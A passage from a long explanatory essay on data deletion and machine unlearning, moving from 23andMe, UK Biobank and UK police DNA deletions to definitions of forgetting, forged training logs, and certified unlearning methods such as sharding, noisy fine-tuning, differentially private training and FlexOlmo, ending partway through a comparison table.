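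TTAM now runs the service as the 23andMe Research Institute. In July 2026, 42 attorneys general settled claims over the breach with the old company's bankruptcy trustee for $18 million, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026). If the states distributed all of it, each of the 6.9 million people affected would get about $2.60. California reached its own $6 million settlement in October with the old company, now called Chrome Holding Co. That settlement still needed court approval, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026). Smalley's *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* (2026) reports that customers keep the right to delete their data and have their samples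 destroyed.

### A biobank and a police database

UK Biobank, a research project that holds samples and health data from about 500,000 volunteers, had to decide what withdrawal would mean before it recruited most of them. Its *Ethics and Governance Framework* (2007) offers three options:

- *No further contact*: UK Biobank stops writing to the volunteer. It keeps using the data and samples, and goes on collecting information from the volunteer's health records.
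- *No further access*: It also stops collecting from health records, but keeps using what it already has.
- *No further use*: It also stops giving researchers the volunteer's data and samples. It destroys the samples, and keeps some information only so that auditors can check what it did.

The grades of withdrawal help because people leave for different reasons. A volunteer who is tired of questionnaires can stop them and still leave 15 years of data available to cancer researchers. UK Biobank warned that even under the strongest option, it might not be able to trace every remnant of a sample it had sent out, and could not remove anyone from analyses already done. Researchers who hold copies of the data receive lists of people who have withdrawn and must leave them out of new work, but UK Biobank depends on hundreds of research teams to do this.

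23andMe's limits are similar, but genetic records can be withdrawn on a large scale. The British police have done it, although only because a court made them.

In 2001 police in Sheffield arrested an 11-year-old boy, known in court as S, for attempted robbery, and a man, Michael Marper, for harassing his partner. A court acquitted S, and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper after the couple reconciled. The police kept the fingerprints, DNA samples and DNA profiles of both, and the law in England and Wales then let them do so indefinitely. A DNA profile contains much less data than a genotype file. At the time, it recorded the lengths of repeated sequences at ten positions, plus a marker for sex, which is enough to match a person to DNA from a crime scene.

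In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), all 17 judges of the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber found that keeping the records violated the right to private life. They objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" power to keep records of people who had not been convicted, whatever their age and however minor the suspected offence. They were especially concerned about the DNA samples, which contain information about health, and noted that police could use DNA profiles to look for relatives.

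Parliament passed the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, and the new rules took effect in October 2013, nearly five years after the judgment. By then, according to the Home Office, the authorities had deleted about 1.77 million DNA profiles and 1.67 million fingerprint records, and destroyed about 7.75 million DNA samples. The samples included those of convicted people, because the police no longer needed the saliva once they had the profile. People did not have to apply for these deletions.

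The police had some advantages over 23andMe and UK Biobank. They had one national database with an entry for each profile and a law that specified which entries to delete, and they had not built hundreds of medical studies on the profiles. Even so, some copies were hard to delete because laboratories had processed samples in batches, and their files mixed the results of innocent and convicted people. In 2011 the minister James Brokenshire told MPs that the laboratories would keep these results without the identifying details, and that the government would count the profiles as deleted.

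## What does it mean for a model to have forgotten a record?

The police could delete a DNA profile by removing its database entry, but the language model trained on Dorota's blog posts has no entry for them. Judging whether the model has forgotten her posts therefore requires a definition of forgetting. The usual definition compares the model with one retrained from scratch without her posts.

### A model that can forget exactly

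Suppose a model is only an average. Four people give the values 2, 4, 6 and 12, and the model is their mean, 6. The person who gave 12 asks for deletion. Four times the mean is the total, so the operator can subtract 12 from it and divide by three:

(4 × 6 − 12) / 3 = 4

The mean of 2, 4 and 6 is also 4. The operator gets exactly what recomputation would give, without looking at the other three values.

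The first method called machine unlearning used the same idea. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Cao and Yang put a small number of sums between the training data and the learning algorithm, so that forgetting a record only required updating the sums.

Subtracting the 12 works because it adds 12 to the total whatever the other values are. A record makes no such fixed contribution to a neural network, and the same blog post would have caused a different adjustment an hour earlier in training. That is why subtracting Dorota's logged step gave the wrong answer in the one-weight toy model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that nevertheless uses this kind of subtraction on real networks. The method, called Amnesiac Machine Learning, logs each record's adjustments and subtracts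 them on request. It takes much less computation than retraining but has the same flaw.

### Matching the retrained model

Training is random because the weights start at random values and the records usually arrive in random order. Two retraining runs on the same data therefore give slightly different models, so we can't expect an unlearning method to reproduce one particular set of weights. Exact unlearning requires the method to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. If retraining without Dorota's data gives model A 70% of the time and model B 30% of the time, an exact method must do the same.

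*Making AI Forget You* (2019), which gave an early formal version of this definition, compares it with perfect secrecy in cryptography. Retraining from scratch is a little like the one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher that needs a secret key as long as the message. Both are simple and meet the standard, but are usually impractical. Unlike encryption, deletion can be both perfect and practical for some learning algorithms, such as taking an average.

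Large neural networks rarely allow exact unlearning, so most researchers accept an approximation. A common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of a computation. It has two parameters, ε and δ, and both of these conditions must hold for every set S of possible models:

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

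Pr[retrained model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in S] + δ

Let S be the set of models that name Dorota's disease when someone asks about her. Suppose that retraining without her posts produces such a model 1% of the time, because the model happens to guess correctly. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so the unlearning method can produce such a model at most about 1.105% of the time, which should satisfy Dorota.

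If ε is 8, then e^ε is about 2,981. The first condition then gives an upper limit of 2,981%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%. Under the second condition, retraining produces a model outside S in 99% of runs, so the unlearning method must do so in at least 99% / 2,981, or about 0.03%, of runs. The method could therefore meet the definition even if about 99.97% of its runs produced a model that names her disease.

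The other parameter, δ, is an allowance for failure. Suppose a developer leaves the model unchanged for a random 1% of deletion requests and retrains properly for the rest. That procedure meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. A developer with a million users therefore needs a δ far below one in a million for the guarantee to mean much to each of them.

*Making AI Forget You* also assumes that people's deletion requests don't depend on the trained model, but a model's output may be why they ask. Suppose the model reveals Dorota's disease, and five alarmed members of her patient group have their own posts deleted. Dorota then asks for the same. A model retrained on the remaining data never uses Dorota's posts, but the other five people's posts are missing from that data because of what the first model revealed about her. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that existing definitions are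 inadequate when requests depend on earlier models in this way, and that protecting deleted records then requires protecting the remaining ones too.

### What a retrained model can still know

A retrained model may still give the right answer about a record it never saw. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain this with a score that the researcher Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020:

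memorisation score = Pr[correct answer after training with the record] − Pr[correct answer after training without it]

Here "correct" means matching the record's label. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "chair". A model trained on the photograph may learn to answer "chair", but a model trained without it will almost certainly answer "cat", so the score can be close to 1. A correctly labelled cat photograph scores close to 0, because a model can learn to answer "cat" from the other cat photographs.

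Unlearning the mislabelled photograph should change the model's answer, but unlearning the ordinary one should change almost nothing. A model retrained without the ordinary photograph would still recognise the cat, so a method that made the original model fail to recognise it would move that model away from the retrained one. Neither a correct answer about a deleted record nor a refusal to answer is enough to show whether a model has forgotten the record.

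### Data, knowledge and outputs

Dorota might want the developer to remove the influence of her posts from the weights. She might want the model to contain no information about her disease from any source. Or she might only want the developer to keep the disease out of the model's output. Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for all of these aims, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee another. Their 2025 NeurIPS position paper relies more on examples than on new experiments.

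One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, so it is much like a model retrained without them. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because its training data includes people's own photographs of him, for instance from Disney World. Similarly, after the developer had removed everything Dorota wrote, a model could still learn about her disease from a friend's post wishing her a quick recovery. A model can even produce a phone number that was removed from its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

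Suppressing an output may require the developer to keep more information. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, and one that stops a chatbot from mentioning Dorota's disease may need a list that includes her name and her disease.

Suppression can also leave a record's wider influence intact. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a developer that trains a model on worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission and later has to unlearn them. The developer could train the model to fail on those particular problems, but any general improvement in mathematics that the model gained from the solutions would remain.

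Removing knowledge is the vaguest of the aims, because nobody can list all the records that contain it. To make a model ignorant of Spiderman, a developer could remove the copyrighted pictures, then Halloween costumes, comic books and spiders, with no obvious place to stop. Even a model that knew nothing about Dorota could discuss her disease if a user pasted one of her old posts into the conversation. Bogen and colleagues call this return of forgotten knowledge through the user's input "ununlearning".

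Researchers have proposed conflicting definitions to clear up the confusion. Yoon and colleagues want "machine unlearning" to mean only matching a model retrained without specified records. Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the specified records are just examples. A company that tells Dorota it has "unlearned" her data could therefore mean either. The retraining standard better fits a deletion request, which covers one person's data, though she may have hoped for more than that standard promises.

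### Other records that teach the same thing

Suppose a fifth person also gives 12. The mean of 2, 4, 6, 12 and 12 is 7.2. Removing one 12 lowers it to 6, and removing both lowers it to 4. If Dorota gave one of the 12s, then 6 is the correct result of forgetting her, even though the other 12 still raises the mean just as hers did.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested this with real models in *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026). They made similar versions of some small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects by altering them. They trained models on the originals and the altered versions, then retrained from scratch without a chosen original. They then used a technique that reconstructs training pictures from a model. The pictures they recovered after retraining still closely resembled the deleted one if similar versions stayed in the training data, but looked little like it if there were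 none.

For language models, retraining took too much compute, so the researchers tried eight unlearning methods that need less. They trained the models on question-answer pairs, with about 50 paraphrases of each pair they planned to delete. In almost every case, the model's answers after unlearning shared more words with the deleted answer if the paraphrases had stayed in the data.

If a record's influence means the difference it made to the model, retraining without the record removes all of it by definition, and what remains in the model comes from the other records. Xu and colleagues instead take the original definition of unlearning to require removing a record's complete influence, including what it shares with similar records, and they conclude that even retraining often fails to meet it.

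Whether Dorota can object depends on whose records those are. If another site reposted her blog, the copies are still about her, so removing only the original is not enough. If another patient wrote a similar story, that patient may want it to stay. For image models, Xu and colleagues suggest removing the most similar pictures along with the chosen one, which improved the results. A developer that did this for Dorota might delete other patients' posts without asking them.

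Their data is an extreme case because they built it to contain many close copies. Most blog posts don't have 50 paraphrases, though a viral one might.

### Training in several stages

Developers usually train language models in stages. A model first learns from a large amount of general text, then from examples of following instructions, and often later from examples of refusing dangerous requests. The order of these stages affects the result, so it is hard to make a model unlearn a record without knowing the model's training history.

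In the one-weight toy model, where each record moves the weight halfway towards its own value, training on Dorota's 10 and then another person's 4 gave 4.5. The reverse order would have given 6. Retraining without Dorota's record gives 2 in both cases.

Suppose the developer no longer has the other person's record. It could try gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the record it wants to forget. Each step pushes the weight away from Dorota's value by half the current distance:

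| Steps | Dorota came first | Dorota came last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 2 | −2.38 | 1 | 3.38 |
| 3 | −8.56 | −3.5 | 5.06 |

The target is 2. The first model comes closest after one step and the second after two, so a developer who doesn't know the order can't tell when to stop. The gap also grows by half at every step.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove a more general version of this. They consider linear regression, a simple kind of model that predicts with a weighted sum, and give it more weights than it needs to fit the data. Two copies of the model train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and each stage includes a penalty for moving far from the previous stage's result. Both copies then go through the same gradient ascent on the records to be forgotten.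 After t steps, once t is large enough, the average squared difference between their predictions is at least

C × (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where C and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the size of the steps and how far apart the two copies started. In the toy model, ρ is 0.5. The predictions keep moving apart, so at some point at least one copy must be far from the retrained model.

A language model is much more complicated than this, so Yu and colleagues also ran experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with between about 1 billion and 14 billion weights. They trained each model in four further stages: following instructions, facts about fictional authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last, and kept the other three in the same order. Then they tried to unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent and two gentler related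 methods. Without the refusal stage, all four versions of a model would have had identical training, so unlearning had the same target for each version.

The results depended on the order of training. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals weakened least when the model had learned them last. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. For some models, the effect on accuracy in school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

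In a smaller experiment, training order also affected whether forgetting extended beyond the targeted wording. The researchers taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answer and then unlearned one. In four of six training orders, only that wording became less likely, and in the other two, both did.

"Impossibility" in the title is a little strong. The barrier applies to methods that use only the records to be forgotten and ignore the order of training. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that also use the remaining data, prepare for deletion during training, or come with a formal guarantee under stronger assumptions. A developer that has kept its data and training history can still consider these methods, though they have drawbacks. A company that downloaded someone else's finished model may have neither the data nor the training history.

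### Why the weights can't settle it

The mean of 2, 4, 6 and 12 is 6, and so is the mean of 3, 6 and 9. Someone who knows only that the mean is 6 can't work out whether 12 was one of the values. Thudi and colleagues argue that much the same is true of a neural network's weights.

Each training step changes the weights by an average over a batch of records, and different batches can have almost the same average. Suppose a developer has a training log that lists the batch used at each step and the resulting weights, and Dorota asks it to remove her posts. For each step that used one of them, the developer finds a batch without her posts that would have changed the weights almost identically, and writes that batch into the log instead. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. It gives the developer a plausible log of training without her posts that ends at exactly the weights it already had.

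Larger batches make forging easier. If the adjustments from single records have variance σ², averages over b records have variance σ²/b, so the averages become more alike as b grows. Thudi and colleagues prove that a forger can get within any nonzero margin of error by making the batches large enough. The proof assumes that all records come independently from the same population, and that the forger can choose the batch size and draw new records indefinitely. No real developer has an endless supply of new records, so they also tried forging with a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, their substitutes typically reproduced a training step with an error of about one millionth.

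"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, and that nobody can establish it from the weights alone. This is a serious problem for any definition that only requires the final weights to be close to weights that could have arisen without the record, because a developer might satisfy it by doing nothing. The (ε, δ) definition is less vulnerable because it concerns how likely a procedure is to produce each kind of model. But one finished model can't show those probabilities, just as one toss can't show that a coin is fair, so someone still has to check that the developer ran the procedure it described.

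Forged logs may be easier to catch than Thudi and colleagues feared. An auditor can repeat the logged steps and check whether the weights match, allowing for small rounding differences between computers. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these differences and compared them with the errors that existing forging methods leave. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the rounding differences in two common number formats, and about 100 times larger in a third, less precise format.

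To fake one person's deletion, a developer would replace a single record in a large batch, which is harder to detect. In the least precise number format, the resulting error was sometimes no larger than rounding error. But the developer would have to replace the record at every training step that used it, and the errors varied widely between steps, so one bad substitute could reveal that the log was forged. An auditor with the original hardware and software can sometimes eliminate rounding differences. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and others proved existing forging methods can't reduce the error to exactly zero.

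A forger might design new data instead of reusing existing records. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, under fairly mild assumptions, only a tiny fraction of possible data points could replace a given record. The forger would therefore probably need very unusual data, which a statistical test might detect.

All of these checks require a training log. Someone with only the finished weights can look for signs that the model memorised Dorota's blog, but can't prove that it never trained on the blog.

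## Which unlearning methods carry a guarantee, and at what cost?

We can't tell from the finished weights whether a model has forgotten Dorota's posts, so a guarantee has to be based on the procedure that produced the weights. Researchers have proved guarantees for several procedures, but most of these procedures work only if the developer prepared before anyone asked for deletion. They also require extra computing time, reduce accuracy, or both.

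### Retraining from scratch

Retraining from scratch without Dorota's posts needs no elaborate proof of removal, because the new model was never trained on them, but the developer has to pay for training a second time.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) report in *FlexOlmo* that one such run, which trained a language model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens, took three days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips. Computing time is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need about 17 times as long, or about seven weeks on the same chips.

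*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights. That seems too strong for the smaller of these models. A rich company can afford three days on 512 chips, but not for every deletion request. It can collect requests and retrain once for all of them, or leave Dorota's posts out of the next model it already plans to train. She then has to wait while the old model stays in use.

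A developer that recorded its training in enough detail can skip part of the retraining. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a program that logs which records went into each batch, along with the random seeds and step sizes, and regularly saves the weights. To delete Dorota's posts, the program loads the last weights saved before training reached her first post. It then repeats the rest of the training, replacing her posts with dummy text that has no effect on the weights. In a test on Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, the program removed a random 5% of the records. All 2,775,208,960 weights were identical to those from a separate run without these records.

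The experiments covered further training of existing models on a single chip, with the software fixed. Reproducing a run exactly across thousands of chips is much harder. How much compute this saves also depends on where the deleted records fall in the training order. If training passes through the data once, deleting a single record at a random position means repeating half the run on average, and deleting nine means repeating 90% of it. Abdullah X therefore does not claim that deletion this way takes little compute.

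### Sharded training

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) reduces the computation needed for retraining by limiting how much of the system each record can influence. Its method, SISA, splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each one independently. The models then vote on how to classify a new picture. If Dorota asks for deletion, the developer can achieve exact unlearning by retraining only the model whose shard contains her record.

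With a million records in 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on about 50,000 records, or 5% of the data. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because they land in different shards. If the developer handles K random requests together, with N records in S shards, the expected number of records to retrain on is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

For 20 requests, this gives about 641,000 records because the requests touch about 13 of the 20 shards. For 60 requests, it gives about 954,000. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard.

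Cutting each shard into slices saves some more time. The developer trains on one slice, stores the weights, adds the next slice, and so on. If Dorota's record is in the last slice, the developer repeats only the last stage. But each stage trains on all the slices so far, so the late stages take the longest, and they nearly always need repeating. For a single request, slicing saves at most a third of the work on average.

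Bourtoule and colleagues measured the combined effect of sharding and slicing, using 20 shards of 50 slices each. Unlearning was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

The results were much worse on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. With 39 requests, the speed-up was only 1.36 times, and the share of photographs with the right category among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. A model trained on one shard has only about 64 photographs of each category to learn from, and combining 20 such models doesn't make up for that. In another test, starting each model from a network already trained on public pictures avoided most of this loss, and the same measure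 fell by less than one point with ten shards. However, the guarantee doesn't cover anyone whose pictures trained the public network.

Whether three requests per shard is enough depends on how many requests arrive and which records they cover. Bourtoule and colleagues cite figures from Google that suggest about one request per million records, which that allowance would easily cover. But a wave of requests like the one after 23andMe's bankruptcy would reach every shard. Dorota's request alone would also reach every shard if she had written 300 posts and the developer had scattered them at random. Keeping each author's posts in one shard would work better, though copies from other sites would still end up in other shards.

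Sharding has greater drawbacks for language models. With 20 shards, each of the 20 models would learn from a twentieth of the text, and every question would have to go through all of them. *Unlearning in LLMs* adds that developers can't introduce sharding after they have trained and released a model.

### A calculated step, plus noise

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) avoid retraining by estimating the weights it would have produced. Training adjusts the weights to make the total error as small as possible. In the earlier example, the model is a single weight, the average of 2, 4, 6 and 12. If the error on each value is half its squared distance from the weight, the total error is smallest at 6.

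To remove the 12, the developer needs two numbers. One is the slope of the 12's own error at the current weight, which is 6 − 12 = −6. The other is the curvature of the remaining error, meaning how fast its slope changes as the weight moves. Each remaining value contributes 1, so the curvature is 3. Newton's method, a standard way of finding the lowest point of a curve, then gives

new weight = old weight + slope / curvature = 6 + (−6) / 3 = 4

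The step gives the average of 2, 4 and 6, which is exactly right because the curvature of a squared error is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the curvature changes over the step, so the result is slightly off.

If removal leaves the weights even slightly different from those of a model retrained without a person's record, the difference can reveal that the record was used. Suppose that one weight stays at zero unless Dorota's record is in the data. If removal leaves it at 0.001, anyone who looks can tell that her record was there. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the error during the original training. This term shifts the weights by an unpredictable amount that hides the difference, and they prove an (ε, δ) guarantee of the kind defined earlier. The differences accumulate over several removals,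 so the developer keeps a running total and retrains when it exceeds a fixed limit.

In one experiment, a model learned to recognise kinds of places, such as bedrooms and churches, from a million pictures. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining, and the model could handle more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 before it needed retraining. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. In a test on handwritten digits, removing oddly shaped ones required the largest corrections. Removing unusual records therefore uses up the budget fastest, and a model is also more likely to have memorised them.

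These results cover only the model's final, linear layer, which was trained on the million pictures. The earlier layers, which turn a picture into a list of features, came from a network trained on a billion Instagram images. Guo and colleagues treat this network as public, so their method does not remove the influence of any of those billion images from it.

The method needs a convex error, which is shaped like a bowl. Retraining has to end at the bowl's single lowest point, and the slope and curvature at the old weights are enough to estimate where that is. A neural network's error has many valleys. Without Dorota's record, training might have ended in a different valley, and measurements taken in the present one can't show whether it would have. Size is also a problem, because the curvature is a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which comes to 64 billion billion entries for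 a model with 8 billion weights.

Newer work has improved the method without removing the restriction. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves that steps of this type reach the target quickly even if the retrained model is far from the original. It also fits the noise to the curvature, but its working example is still regression with linear models. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) reports that most certified methods need a convex error or a single best solution, and only a handful need neither.

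### Certificates for neural networks

One of that handful is noisy fine-tuning, which Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, proved to work whatever the shape of the error. In its main version the developer does the following:

1. It shrinks the weights if their overall size exceeds a limit.
2. It continues training on the remaining data, but caps the length of each step and adds random noise to every weight.
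3. After enough steps to reach the chosen ε and δ, it stops adding noise and trains normally until the model works well again.

The limit ensures that the original model and a retrained one start this process within a known distance of each other. Each noisy step then blurs the difference, until an observer can hardly tell which model the developer started from.

Koloskova and colleagues tested this on a network with about 20,000 weights that sorts small pictures into ten categories. They deleted a random 10% of the data at ε = 1. The noise cut the network's accuracy to almost nothing, but it recovered to 40% after 10 passes through the data, whereas retraining took 18. At 50% accuracy the gap was smaller, with 23 passes against 30. In a harder test with 100 categories, they applied unlearning only to the last layers of a larger network and needed 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

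Saving two passes out of 34 hardly justifies a proof, and larger networks do worse. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) ran noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, a small image model with a few million weights. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of normal training didn't restore it. This happens because every weight gets its own noise, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the cap on the useful part of each step stays the same. Going from 20,000 weights to 8 billion would make the total noise about 630 times larger.

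Dolgova and Stich reduce the damage by adding noise to one block of weights at a time and freezing the rest, which prevented most of the collapse. They also changed how the amount of noise is set, which weakens the certificate. That amount depends on how far apart the original and retrained models could be. Koloskova and colleagues assume the worst case. Dolgova and Stich instead estimate the actual distance, so their guarantee holds only if the estimate is right. Measuring the distance directly would mean retraining the model, which is what the developer wanted to avoid.

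A good reason to give up the worst case is that a method with a worst-case certificate can't reliably produce good models and also be much faster than the fastest retraining. Such a certificate applies to any starting point within its limit, including a network with random weights. Suppose noisy fine-tuning turned a trained model into a good unlearned one in a tenth of the time the fastest retraining takes. Under the certificate, fine-tuning from random weights would have to give nearly the same result in the same time. But training from random weights is retraining, so it can't be faster than the fastest retraining.

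If the argument is sound, someone who starts from random weights should also be able to save most of the passes that Koloskova and colleagues saved. Their method would then be fast because it is a good way to begin training, rather than because it kept anything from the old model. A run from random weights would settle this.

*SoK* (2026), a survey, lists other methods, which approximate the curvature of deep networks or change only the most important weights. These methods often rely on further assumptions about the error.

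### Limiting influence in advance

Differentially private training limits each record's influence while the model is learning. For each record in a batch, the program computes the adjustment that record would cause to the weights and shortens it if it exceeds a maximum length. It then sums the adjustments, adds random noise, and uses the result to update the weights. No record can contribute more than the maximum to a batch's sum, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether a given record contributed at all.

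If Dorota later asks for deletion, the developer erases the stored text and leaves the model unchanged. Guo and colleagues point out that this already meets their definition of certified removal. Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept it as unlearning, because the limit on a record's influence must be above zero for the model to learn anything. Both are right about the mathematics. The developer can honestly tell Dorota that her posts never had much influence on the model, but not that their influence has been removed.

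*VaultGemma* (2025) describes Google's language model of the same name, which has 1 billion weights and was trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, including one record can make an answer at most about 7.4 times as likely. This limit is loose, but tests suggest the real effect is smaller. Google's team prompted the model with the openings of about a million passages from its training data and found no memorisation, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model they compared.

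The loss of quality is large. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on a set of trivia questions, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 scored 61.0%. Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap, but Google's team judged VaultGemma comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

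Private training also makes models state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues trained GPT-J, an older 6-billion-weight model, on Wikipedia articles it had never seen, then had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, an automatic checker found support for 37.7% of the model's claims after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8. The figure was 32.9% before any of this training, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. The private model made up facts rather than just leaving out the rare ones it had failed to learn.

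#### One person, many records

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Dorota blogged for six years. If a model is private for one record, a general formula that Koloskova and colleagues cite gives the guarantee for k records together: ε becomes kε, and δ becomes k × e^(kε) × δ. Applied to VaultGemma, this gives:

| Sequences from one person | ε | e^ε | δ |
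|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.00000000011 |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 0.000000012 |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 0.000012 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.53 |

At ten sequences, or about 7,500 words, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. It permits complete failure about half the time, and the limit for the other half rules out almost nothing. Ten sequences may have had little influence among 13 trillion tokens of training data, but a developer can't promise Dorota that without proof. A finer calculation might give better figures.

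Copies cause the same problem because the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record, and the program that assembled VaultGemma's training data could pick a single document up to seven times. A developer could instead limit each person's influence if it knew who wrote what, but it usually doesn't know this for text taken from the web.

It takes less compute to train an ordinary model first and use differential privacy only for later training on sensitive data. *VaultGemma* warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the later training doesn't erase anything the model has already memorised.

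### Keeping the data separable

A developer can also build a system that keeps its training examples separate. The simplest is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the examples and gives a new case the label of the most similar one. Guo and colleagues note that deletion is trivial and exact, because the developer just erases the stored example.

Retrieval databases work on this principle. The language model's weights stay fixed, and software looks up documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the input. If Dorota's posts are only in the database, erasing them from it and from any caches and search indexes removes them from future answers. If the model also trained on her posts, their influence on the weights has to be removed too. Commercial assistants have leaked personal details after users erased their stored memories, so a developer has to check that the database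 was the only place that held the data.

For data that should shape the weights, developers can train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, while the main model stays frozen. If each hospital's data has its own adapter, for example, a developer can remove one hospital's influence by deleting its adapter. Abdullah X describes several related designs for exact unlearning. One gives each part of the data its own adapter layers, another gives each part a tunable prompt, and a third trains no weights and instead puts examples into the model's input.

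FlexOlmo, the system by Shi and colleagues, does this on a much larger scale. It starts with the 7-billion-weight model trained on public text. The owner of each further dataset copies part of that model, called an expert, and trains only the copy, on 50 billion tokens of their own data. A router then decides which experts process each token. The version with the public expert and seven others, for material such as news, computer code and Reddit posts, has 37 billion weights. To withdraw the news data, the developer removes the news expert. In a test, this made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

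Keeping the data apart lowers performance surprisingly little. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four experts averaged 47.8 across a set of tests. A model of similar design trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much.

One optional step makes removal inexact. After combining the experts, Shi and colleagues adjust the whole router on public text that resembles the owners' data. This adapts the remaining experts' parts of the router to the news expert, and removing that expert doesn't undo the change. To keep removal exact, a developer would have to repeat the step without the news expert or skip it, and skipping it lowered test scores by about one point.

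The main drawback for Dorota is that an expert covers a whole dataset. If her posts were among millions used to train a "blogs" expert, the developer could either discard the expert, and everyone's blogs with it, or retrain it without her posts. Retraining would take a twentieth as many tokens as training the public model did, the same share as retraining one shard in 20.

### Requests that depend on the model

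The proof for sharded training also fails when a model's own output prompts the deletion requests, as it did for Dorota's patient group. Suppose a developer has split 1,000 patients' records at random into 20 shards of 50, and the model for shard 7 starts to reveal diagnoses. All 50 people in that shard notice and ask for deletion. The developer deletes the shard's records and leaves the other 19 models unchanged.

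If the developer had retrained from scratch on the remaining 950 records, it would have spread them over all 20 shards. Unlearning therefore gives a different result from retraining, even though the developer followed the procedure perfectly. The empty shard is also a clue that the people who left were reacting to something one model revealed about them.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that sharding gives exact unlearning if deletion requests don't depend on the models, and offers a fix for when they do. The developer chooses each shard independently, so a record may be in several shards or in none, and publishes predictions with differential privacy so that they reveal little about the split. The guarantee is then approximate, and one deletion may require retraining several models.

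Noisy fine-tuning has a similar gap. The definition Koloskova and colleagues use covers a series of requests, but not requests that people choose after seeing the earlier models. Retraining from scratch with a new random split avoids the shard problem but not the patient-group problem.

### The methods compared

The developer that trained on Dorota's blog made none of these preparations, so it can either retrain or try noisy fine-tuning, which researchers have tested only on far smaller networks. The other methods in the table could help people whose data the developer collects for its next model.

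| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Exact | Developer still has the remaining data | The full training cost: for 7 billion weights, 512 chips for three days | Any model the developer can train |
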